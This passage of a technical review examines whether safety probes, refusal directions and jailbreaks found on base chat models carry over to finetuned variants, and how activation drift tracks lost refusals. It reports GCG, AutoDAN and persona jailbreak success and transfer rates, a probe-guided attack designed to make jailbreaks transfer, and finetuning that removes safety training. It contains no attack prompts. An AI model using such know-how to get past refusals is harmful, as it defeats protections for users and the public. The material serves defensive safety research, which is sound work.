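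Tsatsos therefore trained classifiers that saw only the text of the prompts. On XSTest, the best of them, which used short sequences of letters, had an AUC of 0.728, well below the probes' 0.878 to 0.931. He then tested the classifiers and probes, without retraining, on a second set of prompts. This set had 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful, both from OR-Bench, and 500 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. On the OR-Bench prompts, the text classifier's AUC fell to 0.640, and the probes' AUCs fell more, to between 0.669 and 0.840. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUC was only 0.03 higher than the text classifier's, and the uncertainty intervals overlapped. These results depend on the accuracy of the benchmark's labels, which come from automated moderation.

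The probes still transferred on these prompts. Their AUC on the successors was between 0.015 lower and 0.053 higher than on the base models. But the ranking of the base models changed with the prompts. Llama-3.1-8B ranked second of the four on XSTest and last on OR-Bench, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from last to second. Someone choosing a base model by probe accuracy could therefore pick a different one depending on the prompts used.

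The probes' cut-offs were less reliable than their rankings. A filter based on a probe blocks prompts that score above a cut-off. At the default cut-off, a 50% predicted probability that the prompt is unsafe, the base models' probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and 0% to 3% of the ordinary instructions. They also flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that merely sound harmful, and the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of them on the distilled models. A cut-off that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

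A probe can fail in these ways while its AUC stays steady, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose safe prompts score −1.5 on average and unsafe ones 1.5, with a standard deviation of 1 and a cut-off at zero. The probe flags about 7% of the safe prompts. If further training adds 1 to every score, the order and the AUC stay the same, but the probe now flags 31% of the safe prompts. Anyone who reuses a base model's probe as a filter for a variant would have to reset the cut-off using prompts like those the variant will receive.

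The OR-Bench results also weaken the evidence from pretrained-only models. Arditi et al. and Kazemi et al. both took their harmless prompts from Alpaca. When Tsatsos compared the toxic prompts with Alpaca instructions rather than with alarming but benign prompts, every probe had an AUC between 0.944 and 0.998, including the Llama probe that barely beat the text classifier on the harder comparison. The activations of pretrained-only models clearly differ between a request for a bomb recipe and a request for health tips. It is harder to say how much of this difference reflects harm rather than topic and vocabulary, though the XSTest results suggest that some of it does.

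### Steering successors with the base model's direction

Probes show what information a model's activations contain. Steering tests whether the model uses that information, by adding or erasing a direction in the activations and checking whether the answers change. If a base model's refusal direction also controls refusal in its variants, the models share part of the mechanism that produces refusals, as well as information that a probe can read.

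For pretrained-only models, the results are mostly negative. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) computed refusal directions for the pretrained-only Llama-3.1-8B and two models trained from it (a version of Tülu 3 trained only on example conversations, and Meta's released chat model). For each combination of direction and model, they erased the direction while the model answered 100 harmful prompts and added it for 100 harmless ones. They counted refusals by matching keywords.

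| Model steered | Direction taken from | Harmful prompts refused after erasing | Harmless prompts refused after adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | no steering | 99% | 1% |
| Tülu 3 | itself | 79% | 100% |
| Tülu 3 | pretrained-only model | 99% | 85% |
| Meta's chat model | no steering | 98% | 0% |
| Meta's chat model | itself | 1% | 100% |
| Meta's chat model | Tülu 3 | 36% | 98% |
| Meta's chat model | pretrained-only model | 95% | 8% |

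The pretrained-only model's direction had almost no effect on Meta's chat model. The results for the Tülu model are more mixed than Du and colleagues' conclusion of limited transfer suggests. Adding the direction made the Tülu model refuse 85% of harmless prompts. Erasing it had no effect, but erasing the Tülu model's own direction had little effect either, so the erasure result is weak evidence that the two models refuse in different ways. Du and colleagues report similar results for Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B.

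Refusal directions transfer better from chat models to pretrained-only models than the other way around. Kissane and colleagues took refusal directions from the chat versions of these same Qwen and Gemma models and used them both to cause and to prevent refusals in the pretrained-only versions. This fits Arditi and colleagues' finding that a chat model's direction is already visible in its pretrained-only base. But it doesn't help predict a chat model's robustness, because extracting the direction requires already having the chat model.

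Du and colleagues also found very low cosine similarity between the refusal directions of the pretrained-only Llama-3.1-8B and Meta's chat model. For the same two models, Tsatsos found safety directions only 24° apart, a cosine of about 0.91. Tsatsos compared the models at the same layer, on prompts with matched wording and no chat formatting. Du and colleagues compared AdvBench requests with Alpaca instructions and chose, for each model, the layer and position where the direction had the most effect on refusal. Two directions from different places in a network can easily be unrelated, even if the models represent harm in the same way. The pretrained-only model also refused only 21% of the harmful prompts, so there was little refusal behavior from which to derive a direction.

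Du and colleagues also computed a direction that separates true from false statements. Unlike with refusal, the pretrained-only model's version was very similar to those of its successors and changed their true-or-false answers about as effectively as their own versions did. The trouble with refusal is therefore probably not a general effect of further training on every direction. Pretraining seems to give a model a fairly stable representation of harm, and post-training then largely determines how this representation leads to a refusal.

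Most developers who worry about losing refusals start from a released chat model, which already has a working refusal direction. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, tested whether that direction still works after finetuning. They took five public variants of Llama-2-7b-Chat and Gemma-2-9B-it, finetuned for medicine, law or finance, and wrote the original chat model's refusal direction into each variant's weights.

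Their method changes one layer so that its output h becomes

h′ = h + β r, with β = α (r · Πh)

where r is the chat model's refusal direction and α sets the strength. Π keeps only the part of the output that lies in the directions most active when the variant responds to harmful prompts. Harmful prompts should therefore get a large push towards refusal, and harmless ones almost none.

An early test on the medical Llama variant, using a simpler version of the method without Π, compared the original chat model's direction with the variant's own. Before any change, jailbreaks with search-tuned strings succeeded 31% of the time. Adding the original direction reduced this to 4%, but adding the variant's own direction at the same layer only reduced it to 25%. So the finetuned model could still respond to the old direction. Chhabra and colleagues found that a shift along the old direction at the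 last token of the prompt was much more specific to harmful prompts than a shift along the new one.

The full method reduced the success rate of the same attack in all five variants. The rate fell from 36% to 0% in the medical Gemma variant and from 66% to 1% in the finance one. In the Llama variants, it fell from 31% to 6% for medicine, 66% to 43% for law and 62% to 47% for finance. Harmful requests from each variant's own field also succeeded less often, with the largest drop in the Gemma finance variant, from 72% to 7%. The rate of false refusals on 1,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions changed little, by between −0.8 and +1.3 percentage points.

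This is good evidence that a chat model's refusal direction often remains usable after finetuning on a specialist field, but weaker evidence that the direction can predict anything. Chhabra and colleagues tuned the strength and other settings for each variant, which requires having the variant. The three Llama variants also share the same starting direction, yet adding it cut the attack's success rate by four fifths in one and by a quarter in another. The finetuning, and perhaps the tuned settings, caused this difference.

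Chhabra and colleagues also found that activations for harmful and harmless prompts were less clearly separated in the medical Llama variant than in the original chat model, whether measured along the old direction, the new one, or a third computed from separate prompts. The layer they studied produced about a quarter less output along each refusal direction, almost entirely because of changed inputs from earlier layers rather than changes to its own weights. The successor models Tsatsos studied came from broad training, often with safety examples included, and if anything separated the prompts slightly better than their base models did. A narrow medical dataset may well have a different effect, so his results may not hold for the typical specialist variant.

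### Recognising harm without refusing

Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal harm score exceeds 1.5. Harmless prompts score 0 on average and harmful ones 3, both with a standard deviation of 1, so the model refuses 93% of harmful prompts. If finetuning raises the cut-off to 4 without changing the scores, the model refuses only 16% of harmful prompts, yet a probe that reads the score has an AUC of 0.98 before and after. Real refusals are more complicated, but the example shows that a probe can remain just as accurate when a model starts refusing far fewer harmful prompts.

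Llama-3.1-8B is close to a real example, with the change in the opposite direction. Tsatsos found that a probe separated unsafe from safe XSTest prompts with an AUC of 0.908 on the base model and 0.925 on Meta's chat model. When Du and colleagues gave the models harmful prompts, the base model refused only 21% and the chat model refused 98%. Post-training therefore changed the model's behaviour greatly but the probe's AUC very little. The prompts came from different sets, but that is very unlikely to explain such a large contrast.

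There is also causal evidence that models represent harm and refusal separately. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, identified a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. Pushing activations along it led models to interpret harmless instructions as harmful. They add in a summary of the work that a model may internally represent an instruction as harmless and still refuse it, so the mismatch can run both ways. Someone who uses a refusal direction to detect harm may therefore not be measuring harmfulness.

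Variants that behave badly can share internal signals too. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) finetuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six narrow datasets of bad behaviour, such as insecure code and risky financial advice. They asked each variant 350 questions, ten times each. The share of questions with at least one harmful answer ranged from 65% for the variant trained on insecure code to 97% for the one trained on security advice. In a preliminary analysis, linear classifiers trained to detect harmful behaviour from one variant's activations also worked well on the others. These classifiers read something about the model's answer, whereas Tsatsos's probes read the request. But again, the fact that a classifier works across variants is little help in predicting how often each one does harm.

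A probe that keeps its accuracy is still useful as a separate safeguard. A company could run it alongside a finetuned model and block the prompts it flags, even if the model would have answered them, but the company would have to reset the probe's cut-off and accept some false alarms. Researchers can also train probes to predict outcomes, such as whether a jailbreak prompt transfers to a variant, rather than whether a prompt is harmful.

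To predict refusal, it would make more sense to measure how strongly the internal signal affects the answer, which steering can do roughly. When Du and colleagues added each model's own refusal direction, the pretrained-only Llama refused 59% of harmless prompts and Meta's chat model refused all of them. A researcher could repeat this measurement on several released chat models, finetune each in the same way, and check whether those with the strongest link between signal and answer lose the fewest refusals.

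## Whether jailbreaks found on a base model work on its variants

A jailbreak that works on a released chat model often works on its finetuned variants too, though far from always. Tan and colleagues ran the largest direct test. Their results imply that, with a standard attack, 36% to 56% of the prompts that broke a chat model also broke its variants, depending on the model. It is less clear whether anyone can predict which prompts will transfer.

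### Forty variants of eight chat models

Tan and colleagues finetuned each of eight released chat models, with 7 to 13 billion weights, on five public datasets: two of everyday instructions, two of programming tasks and one of school mathematics. The finetuning was mild, a single pass at a low learning rate. On plain harmful requests, the base models and their variants all had ASRs near zero, so the variants had kept most of their refusals.

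The main attack was GCG, the best-known method for finding the near-gibberish strings that get past refusals. Tan and colleagues ran it on each base model for 100 requests from AdvBench and tried the resulting prompts, unchanged, on the five variants. They counted a transfer only if the prompt worked on both models:

transfer rate = prompts that work on both models / all prompts

The base model's ASR therefore caps the transfer rate. Only 24 of the 100 prompts worked on Llama-2-13b-Chat, so the transfer rate to its variants could not exceed 24%, even if the variants complied with every prompt. Dividing the transfer rate by the base model's ASR gives a fairer figure, the share of prompts successful on the base model that also work on the variant. This assumes that both rates describe the same prompts, which the paper implies but doesn't state.

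| Base model | ASR on base model | Transfer rate | Share of working prompts that transfer | ASR when attacking variants directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 45% | 24.4% | 54% | 47.4% |
| Llama-2-13b-Chat | 24% | 9.4% | 39% | 29.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 34% | 12.4% | 36% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek-7B-Chat | 43% | 17.2% | 40% | 43.8% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 48% | 17.8% | 37% | 48.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 54% | 30.0% | 56% | 59.0% |
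| Gemma-7B-it | 64% | 24.4% | 38% | 65.0% |
| Baichuan2-7B-Chat | 72% | 39.6% | 55% | 70.2% |

The transfer rate also leaves out prompts that fail on the base model but work on the variant, so it doesn't measure how vulnerable the variant is. The last column is a closer measure. When Tan and colleagues ran GCG on the Llama-2-7b variants themselves, it succeeded 47.4% of the time, almost twice the transfer rate.

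That column also bears on inherited robustness, although the paper doesn't discuss it in those terms. The base models rank in the same order by ASR as their variants do under direct attack. The correlation between the two sets of ASRs is 0.99, far above the 0.71 needed for significance with eight base models. The match also holds on other sets of requests. GCG's success rate on Gemma was 64% for AdvBench, 41% for HarmBench and 20% for a third set, and on Gemma's variants it was 65.0%, 41.8% and 20.2%. A second attack, AutoDAN, gave a similarly close match.

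After mild finetuning, the base model's attack success rate (ASR) was an excellent predictor of its variants' ASR under the same attack. This probably doesn't extend to finetuning that seriously weakens refusals. In tests by Seth and colleagues, the model that refused least before finetuning on code refused most afterwards. The match between base and variant ASR is also surprisingly close given how much Fraser and colleagues' results varied between identical finetuning runs, so the comparison would be worth repeating with several runs per variant.

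### Is it ancestry, or just a good jailbreak?

A jailbreak prompt might work on a variant because the variant inherited a weakness from its base model, or because the prompt works on most models. To distinguish these explanations, Tan and colleagues also tried prompts made on unrelated base models. Prompts made on a variant's own base model consistently transferred better.

This comparison is hard to interpret on its own, since some base models yield more working prompts and some variants are easier targets. Neither difference easily explains one result from Tan and colleagues, who used GCG to make prompts jointly on Llama-2-7b-Chat and Vicuna-7B, which is also derived from Llama 2. These prompts had a transfer rate of 40.2% on variants of Llama-2-7b-Chat, but only 21.8% on the Baichuan variants, the easiest targets for GCG. On variants of Llama-2-13b-Chat, the rate was 0.6%. The 13-billion-parameter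 model comes from the same developer and had much the same training, so variants seem to inherit weaknesses from a particular set of weights rather than from the model family. Chang and colleagues likewise found that weak spots depend mostly on the individual pretraining run.

Sharing a base model matters less for stronger jailbreaks. Tan and colleagues also developed their own attack, which uses probes of the base model to favour prompts that are likely to transfer. Its transfer rate was 62.6% to 89.0% on variants of the same base model, and often exceeded 60% on variants of unrelated models. Prompts made on Qwen-7B-Chat worked better on the DeepSeek variants than on Qwen's own. Two people reviewed a sample of 50 successes from this attack and judged that 37 responses gave specific harmful help, while the other 13 were vague or incomplete and so of doubtful use to an attacker.

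### LoRA, further safety training and compressed variants

Tan and colleagues used the same attack to test other ways of making a variant, each time with Alpaca as the finetuning data. Averaged over the eight base models, the transfer rates were:

| Variant | Average transfer rate |
|---|---|
| Full finetuning | 75% |
| LoRA | 77% |
| Full finetuning, then reinforcement learning from human feedback | 67% |
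| Full finetuning, then compression to 8 bits per weight | 76% |
| Full finetuning, then compression to 4 bits per weight | 74% |

For every base model finetuned both ways, the LoRA variant was at least as vulnerable to transferred prompts as the fully finetuned one. LoRA added only about 0.06% as many parameters as the base model has. The 70-billion-parameter models were finetuned only with LoRA, and their transfer rates were between 52% and 64%, so it is unknown whether full finetuning would preserve as many jailbreaks at that size.

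Reinforcement learning lowered the transfer rate by 5 to 13 points. With 100 prompts, a difference of this size could be chance for one model, but the rate fell for all eight. Changing the learning rate and the number of passes over the data had no systematic effect on transfer to a Llama-2-7b variant, so these results do not establish that fewer jailbreaks work on variants that differ more from their base model.

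A developer can also add harmful requests with refusals to the finetuning data. Adding 1,000 of them lowered the average transfer rate from 76% to 65%. Tan and colleagues designed a defence that lowered it to 26%. In this defence, the developer secretly reorders the model's neurons and rescales parts of its attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, before finetuning. These changes don't affect the model's outputs.

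This last result is puzzling because the altered model gives the same answers as the original, so before finetuning, every jailbreak that works on one also works on the other. The protection must arise during finetuning. Reordering neurons shouldn't affect finetuning, so the likely cause is the rescaling, which changes how much an update of a given size matters in different parts of the model. If the result holds up, two variants could start from models that behave identically, be finetuned on the same data, and still inherit very different numbers of jailbreaks.

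### Can a probe tell which prompts will transfer?

The probes behind the attack are the most direct attempt to predict from a base model's activations which prompts will transfer. Tan and colleagues used GCG to make prompts for 400 AdvBench requests and recorded the base model's activations on each prompt. They trained linear probes on transfer results from four variants, then tested them on the fifth. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, accuracy rose to about 75% by layer 15 and stayed near or above that level in later layers. This held even when the fifth variant was the only one finetuned on mathematics.

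An accuracy of 75% is hard to interpret unless we know how many of the prompts transferred. In the main test, 24.4% of prompts transferred to the Llama-2-7b variants. If the 400 prompts transferred at a similar rate, always predicting "no transfer" would be right about 76% of the time. Tan and colleagues avoided this problem with a related probe that predicts whether a prompt works on the base model. They tested that probe on equal numbers of successes and failures, but don't say whether they did the same for the transfer probe.

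A test set with equal numbers of transfers and non-transfers would not solve the whole problem, because a prompt that fails on the base model also counts as a non-transfer. At the rates in the main test, about 55 of every 100 prompts fail on the base model, 21 work only on the base model, and 24 work on both. A rule that predicts transfer whenever a prompt works on the base model classifies the 24 and the 55 correctly, for an accuracy of 79%. On the balanced test set, it would be right about all the transfers and 55 of every 76 non-transfers, which averages to 86%. An attacker can follow this rule without a probe by trying the prompt on the base model.

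| Prompts in the test | Always giving the commoner answer | Predicting transfer if the prompt works on the base model |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts, in their natural proportions | 76% | 79% |
| Equal numbers of transfers and non-transfers | 50% | 86% |
| Only prompts that work on the base model | 54% | 54% |

An accuracy of about 75% would be impressive only in the third case. At one point the paper says the predictor takes prompts that already work on the base model, which would match this case. But the formal definition of a transfer also requires success on the base model, which would be unnecessary if the researchers had already removed the prompts that failed there.

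The paper says that the fifth variant was new to the probe, but not whether the probe had seen the test prompts during training. This matters because a prompt produces the same base-model activations whichever variant it is later tried on. With 4,096 activations and at most 400 prompts, a linear probe can fit almost any pattern of labels, so it could memorise which prompts transferred to the other four variants. High accuracy on the fifth would then show that variants of the same model tend to be vulnerable to the same prompts, but not that activations can be used to predict whether a new prompt will transfer.

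For the attack, Tan and colleagues used only layers where the probe passed a permutation test, which compares the results with those from shuffled labels. The probes therefore probably learned something, but a probe that detected success on the base model or memorised prompts could also pass.

More accurate probes did not lead to better attacks either. At the last layer of Llama-2-7b-Chat, the linear probe was 77.4% accurate, and the attack based on it had a transfer rate of 69%. Two non-linear probes were 80.5% and 82.7% accurate, but attacks based on them had transfer rates of 2% and 3%. A better test of a probe would use only new prompts that work on the base model, and report how well the probe ranks them by their success on a new variant.

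### Do similar models share jailbreaks?

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied what makes two models share jailbreaks. They tested 20 released chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion weights. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, for a total of 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten responses per prompt from each model. A judge model gave each response a StrongREJECT score.

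For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues calculated an AUC for how well a prompt's strength on one model (the source) predicts its success on the other (the target). Strength is the average score of the source's ten responses to the prompt. The prompt succeeds if at least one of the target's ten responses scores 0.5 or more.

They measured the similarity of two models using 10,000 harmless Alpaca prompts. For each prompt, they took a model's activations at the last token, four fifths of the way through its layers, and found the 100 other prompts with the closest activations. Two models are similar if prompts have the same neighbours in both. This measure can compare models with different numbers of layers and activations.

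Suppose there are only four prompts, about boiling an egg, poaching an egg, boiling potatoes and roasting potatoes, and each has one nearest neighbour. The first model pairs the two egg prompts with each other and the two potato prompts with each other. The second model agrees, except that its nearest neighbour for boiling an egg is boiling potatoes. Each model produces four links from a prompt to its neighbour. Three links appear in both models and five appear in at least one, so

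similarity = links in both models / links in either model = 3/5 = 0.6

When each prompt has 100 neighbours, a similarity of 0.28 means that two models share about 44 of them on average, compared with about one by chance.

Pairs with high similarity always had a high AUC, while the AUC of less similar pairs varied widely. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) called the overall correlation loose. It was tighter among models with at least 14 billion weights, but there were only six of these.

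### How much does shared ancestry explain?

Angell and colleagues count 380 pairs of source and target models, but they averaged the two directions, so only 190 pairs are distinct. Of these, 57 are within a single family. In his talk, Angell said that models from the same family are more similar, as one would expect if they learned from the same data or from each other. They may also have had similar safety training. Shared ancestry could therefore produce both the similarity and the shared jailbreaks, even if neither causes the other. Three of the six larger models are 70-billion-parameter Llamas, so a few closely related pairs could account for much of the trend.

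Some strategies may also be strong or weak on almost every model, so a high AUC between two models could reflect which strategies work in general. A natural baseline would be the prompt's average strength on all the other models. If this average predicted success on the target as well as the prompt's strength on the source did, the prediction would not require knowing how similar the source and target were.

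The AUC also doesn't measure how many prompts transfer. Suppose all the prompts rank in the same order on two models, but the first model complies with 50% of them and the second with 5%. The first model's scores then predict which prompts work on the second with an AUC of 1, but nine out of ten prompts that work on the first fail on the second.

Angell measured similarity between models using their activations on harmless prompts, which is a serious problem for applying the result to finetuned variants. Most variants are very similar to their base model, and predicting their robustness requires knowing whether their refusals changed. During Angell's talk, a listener pointed out that a Llama model would have almost the same activations on harmless prompts before and after refusal training, but would refuse very differently. Angell agreed that such a counterexample was possible. He had chosen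 harmless prompts because he thought a correlation would be more striking if the similarity measure had nothing to do with refusal.

### Making two models more alike

To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues made models from different families more similar. They finetuned a student model on a teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless Alpaca instructions. To preserve the student's refusals, they added 5,120 refusals that the student had written. They used none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests.

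They did this for three pairs of models. In the largest pair, with Gemma-2 27B as the teacher and Qwen2.5-14B as the student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours to 59. It rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the student afterwards worked better on the teacher than jailbreaks that had been strong on the student before. This held for both the fixed set of prompts and new prompts made on the student. The gains were largest for the largest pair and small for the smallest.

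The experiment shows that models don't need common ancestry to share more jailbreaks. The final version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* concludes that greater similarity causes more transfer. This goes somewhat further than the evidence, because finetuning on another model's answers also changes much else, including the student's style and which requests it refuses.

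Finetuning also changes which prompts are strong on the student. Angell gave an example in which Qwen2.5-7B was finetuned on answers from Llama-3.1-8B. A persona jailbreak called AIM originally had an average score of almost 0.9 on the Qwen model but was weak on the Llama model. After finetuning, the Qwen model began to refuse AIM prompts, so they dropped out of the set of strong prompts. This alone raises the measured transfer to Llama. The two models did become vulnerable to more similar jailbreaks, but this doesn't show that the similarity of their activations was the cause. Training the student for just as long on a third model's answers would be a useful control.

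The AIM example is also direct evidence about variants, because the Qwen student is a finetuned variant. AIM was one of the strongest jailbreaks on the student's base model, but it no longer worked reliably after finetuning on everyday instructions with some refusals mixed in. Angell said that the same kind of finetuning without refusals destroyed the student's safety training. A jailbreak found on a base model may therefore fail on a variant whose developer included some refusals in the finetuning data. If the developer left them out, the variant may comply with harmful requests without a jailbreak.

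Some independent evidence suggests that similar internals matter. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) studied attacks that alter a model's activations directly, without changing the prompt. These attacks jailbroke the language models they were made for but did not transfer to others. They could transfer between models that process both images and text if those models represented their inputs similarly enough. Finetuned variants usually represent inputs much as their base model does, which would help explain why they share so many jailbreaks.

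### Different attacks may need different predictors

Tan and colleagues trained their probes only on GCG prompts, so the probes may not work for other jailbreaks. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested whether such probes generalise. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods and trained probes on five chat models, using the activations at the last token of the prompt. Each probe predicted whether a jailbreak would succeed on a single model, not whether it would transfer to a variant.

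On new prompts from attacks included in their training data, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three of the models and at least 70% accurate for the other two. These tests used equal numbers of successful and failed jailbreaks, so guessing would give 50%. Kirch and colleagues then repeated the training without one of the most successful attacks and tested the probes on that attack. The average accuracy of the linear probes fell to between 41% and 64% for four of the models, but was 79% for Ministral-8B, which had no explicit safety finetuning. Using non-linear probes did not solve the problem of low accuracy on attacks left out of training.

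Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks rely on different features of the prompt. The probes' accuracies may overstate how much these features differ. Attacks vary greatly in how often they succeed, so a probe's cut-off could be wrong for a new attack even if the probe still ranked the prompts well. An AUC would have shown whether it did.

They also found signs that some of these features are non-linear, meaning that no single direction in the activations captures them. On 100 plain harmful requests, steering the models with linear probes could raise average compliance from 21.0% to 27.8% or lower it to 15.2%. Steering with small neural networks as probes raised it to 41.0% or lowered it to 4.8%. The attack by Tan and colleagues, by contrast, worked only with linear probes, but it had to find text that would produce the right activations, whereas steering changes the activations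 directly.

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found more similarity between attacks than Kirch and colleagues did. They extracted a direction from one class of jailbreaks and used it to weaken jailbreaks of quite different kinds. They also found that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduce how harmful a prompt appears in the model's activations. The two groups' results are compatible if different attacks bypass refusals through different mechanisms but share a late step that weakens the model's internal representation of harm. Steering could then block many attacks at that step, while a probe trained to separate successful from failed prompts might still depend on details of each attack. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks may share features their probes could not detect.

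The kind of attack also affects how often jailbreaks transfer. In the final version of their paper, Angell and colleagues report that jailbreaks that give the model a persona transfer between models far more often than those that encode the request in a cipher. Tan and colleagues' results show that the attack can even change which base model's jailbreaks transfer more often to its variants. With GCG, 54% of the prompts that worked on Llama-2-7b-Chat also worked on its variants, compared with 40% for DeepSeek-7B-Chat. With AutoDAN, the figures were 34% for Llama and 79% for DeepSeek.

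## How activations drift during finetuning, and whether drift tracks lost safety

Finetuning changes the activations a model computes for a given prompt, a change usually called *representation drift*. Several studies found that models refused less often the further they drifted, so drift might be a warning sign that finetuning is damaging safety. But a model can also drift far and keep refusing, or drift very little and stop refusing. Findings differ partly because researchers measure drift in different ways.

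### Ways to measure drift

Let h be the base model's activation for a prompt at some layer, and h′ the variant's activation for the same prompt at the same layer. The simplest measure is how far the activation has moved, averaged over many prompts:

distance = average of ‖h′ − h‖

This counts movement in every direction equally, whether or not it has anything to do with refusal.

Another approach is to compute the refusal direction separately in the base model (r) and in the variant (r′), and take the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the direction has not turned:

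cos θ = (r · r′) / (‖r‖ ‖r′‖)

If refusal depends on k directions rather than one, the same idea gives

subspace drift = 1 − (cos θ₁ + … + cos θₖ) / k

where the angles are between the best-matching directions in the old and new sets.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) ignores where the activations are and compares how they are arranged. For each model, researchers subtract the average activation and build a table K of the dot products between every pair of prompts. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables:

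CKA = sum(K × K′) / √(sum(K × K) × sum(K′ × K′))

Each sum adds the products of matching entries. CKA is 1 if the prompts have the same arrangement in the variant as in the base model, apart from a shift, rotation or uniform rescaling of the whole arrangement. Drift is 1 − CKA.

Some measures count only movement that seems relevant to safety. If the rows of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span a "safety subspace", then

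safety drift = average of ‖U(h′ − h)‖

Dividing this by the total distance gives the share of the movement that lies in the subspace. With a single direction ŝ that points from compliance towards refusal, it is possible to keep the sign:

signed movement = (h′ − h) · ŝ

A negative value means that the activation has moved away from refusal.

Finally, researchers can check whether harmful and harmless prompts are still far apart. If m is the average activation for each group, then

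separation ratio = ‖m′harmful − m′harmless‖ / ‖mharmful − mharmless‖

A ratio below 1 means finetuning has moved the groups closer together. A related measure, the Fisher score, divides the distance between the two groups' averages by the spread within the groups, because the same distance separates tight groups better than loose ones.

### Two variants in two dimensions

Suppose a base model's activations consist of only two numbers. Harmful prompts are at (5, 2), harmless ones are at (1, 2), and the later layers produce a refusal whenever the first number exceeds 3. Two finetuned variants keep this rule. Variant A adds 10 to the second number for every prompt, so harmful prompts move to (5, 12) and harmless ones to (1, 12). Variant B moves harmful prompts to (2.5, 2) and doesn't move harmless ones.

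| Measure | Variant A | Variant B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance moved by harmful prompts | 10 | 2.5 |
| Cosine between old and new refusal directions | 1 | 1 |
| CKA | 1 | 1 |
| Signed movement towards refusal | 0 | −2.5 |
| Separation ratio | 1 | 0.375 |
| Still refuses harmful prompts | Yes | No |

Variant A drifts four times as far as variant B but refuses exactly as before, while variant B no longer refuses at all. The cosine does not detect this loss because the refusal direction has become shorter without turning. CKA does not detect it either, though in a real model it would probably fall a little because the other differences between prompts would not shrink by the same factor.

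Even the signed movement and the separation ratio would show nothing if finetuning raised only the later layers' cut-off for refusing.

### Evidence that drift accompanies lost safety

In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) finetuned three chat models with LoRA for ten epochs on 6,659 reasoning examples and 10,000 everyday instructions, recomputing the refusal direction along the way. In all three models, the direction turned steadily away from the original. It moved fastest in the first epoch, and the drift was strong in the layers closest to the output. The average attack success rate over two sets of plain requests and four kinds of jailbreak rose by 50 to 66 percentage points.

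To test whether the drift caused the loss of safety, they repeated the training with a penalty for changing how far each training example's activations extend along the original refusal direction. They applied either a mild penalty throughout training or a strong one only at the start, before switching to ordinary finetuning.

| Base model | ASR before finetuning | After ordinary finetuning | With mild penalty throughout | With strong penalty at the start |
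|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 6.1% | 61.2% | 28.8% | 20.5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 5.7% | 71.3% | 62.7% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.9% | 69.1% | 36.3% | 33.5% |

The penalty reduced both the drift and the ASR. Accuracy on reasoning problems stayed within one point of ordinary finetuning, so the penalised models were not safer just because they had learned less. These ASRs come from a keyword list, but GPT-4o's harmfulness ratings moved the same way. The weak result for Llama-3 under the mild penalty suggests that drift along this direction is only part of the problem, at least in that model. Combining the penalty with 1,000 safety examples in the training data lowered the ASR to 9–18%, but this is weaker evidence about drift because safety examples also teach refusal directly.

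The closest match between drift and ASR comes from Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*. They trained small edits to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on just ten harmful examples, keeping the weights frozen, and measured subspace drift as training went on:

| Checkpoint | Subspace drift | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.07 | 11% |
| 200 | 0.13 | 17% |
| 400 | 0.19 | 23% |
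| 700 | 0.25 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 0.31 | 41% |

Drift and ASR have a correlation of 0.99, but so do checkpoint number and ASR, so measuring drift here adds nothing beyond knowing how long training has run. Almost anything that grows during training would correlate with ASR in a single run.

Asif and Amiri have better evidence from varying a penalty on edits within the refusal subspace. As they strengthened the penalty, final drift fell from 0.31 to 0.05 and ASR fell from 41% to 7%, its level before finetuning. The score on useful tasks fell slightly, from 0.781 to 0.749. The runs were equally long, and they show roughly the same relation between drift and ASR as the checkpoints do. For example, a drift of 0.15 goes with an ASR of 17%. This evidence still comes from one model, and the penalty may also have stopped it from learning the harmful examples.

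They also tested finetuning on harmless mathematics, medical questions and general instructions. After ordinary LoRA finetuning, attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct succeeded 33% to 40% of the time, compared with 3.5% to 5.5% for their method. But LoRA changes weights while their method edits activations, so the penalty may not explain the whole gap.

### Drift on harmful prompts compared with drift on harmless ones

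Any finetuning that teaches a model something will change its activations. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, tried to separate this general change from damage to safety by computing

CKA drift ratio = (1 − CKA on harmful prompts) / (1 − CKA on harmless prompts)

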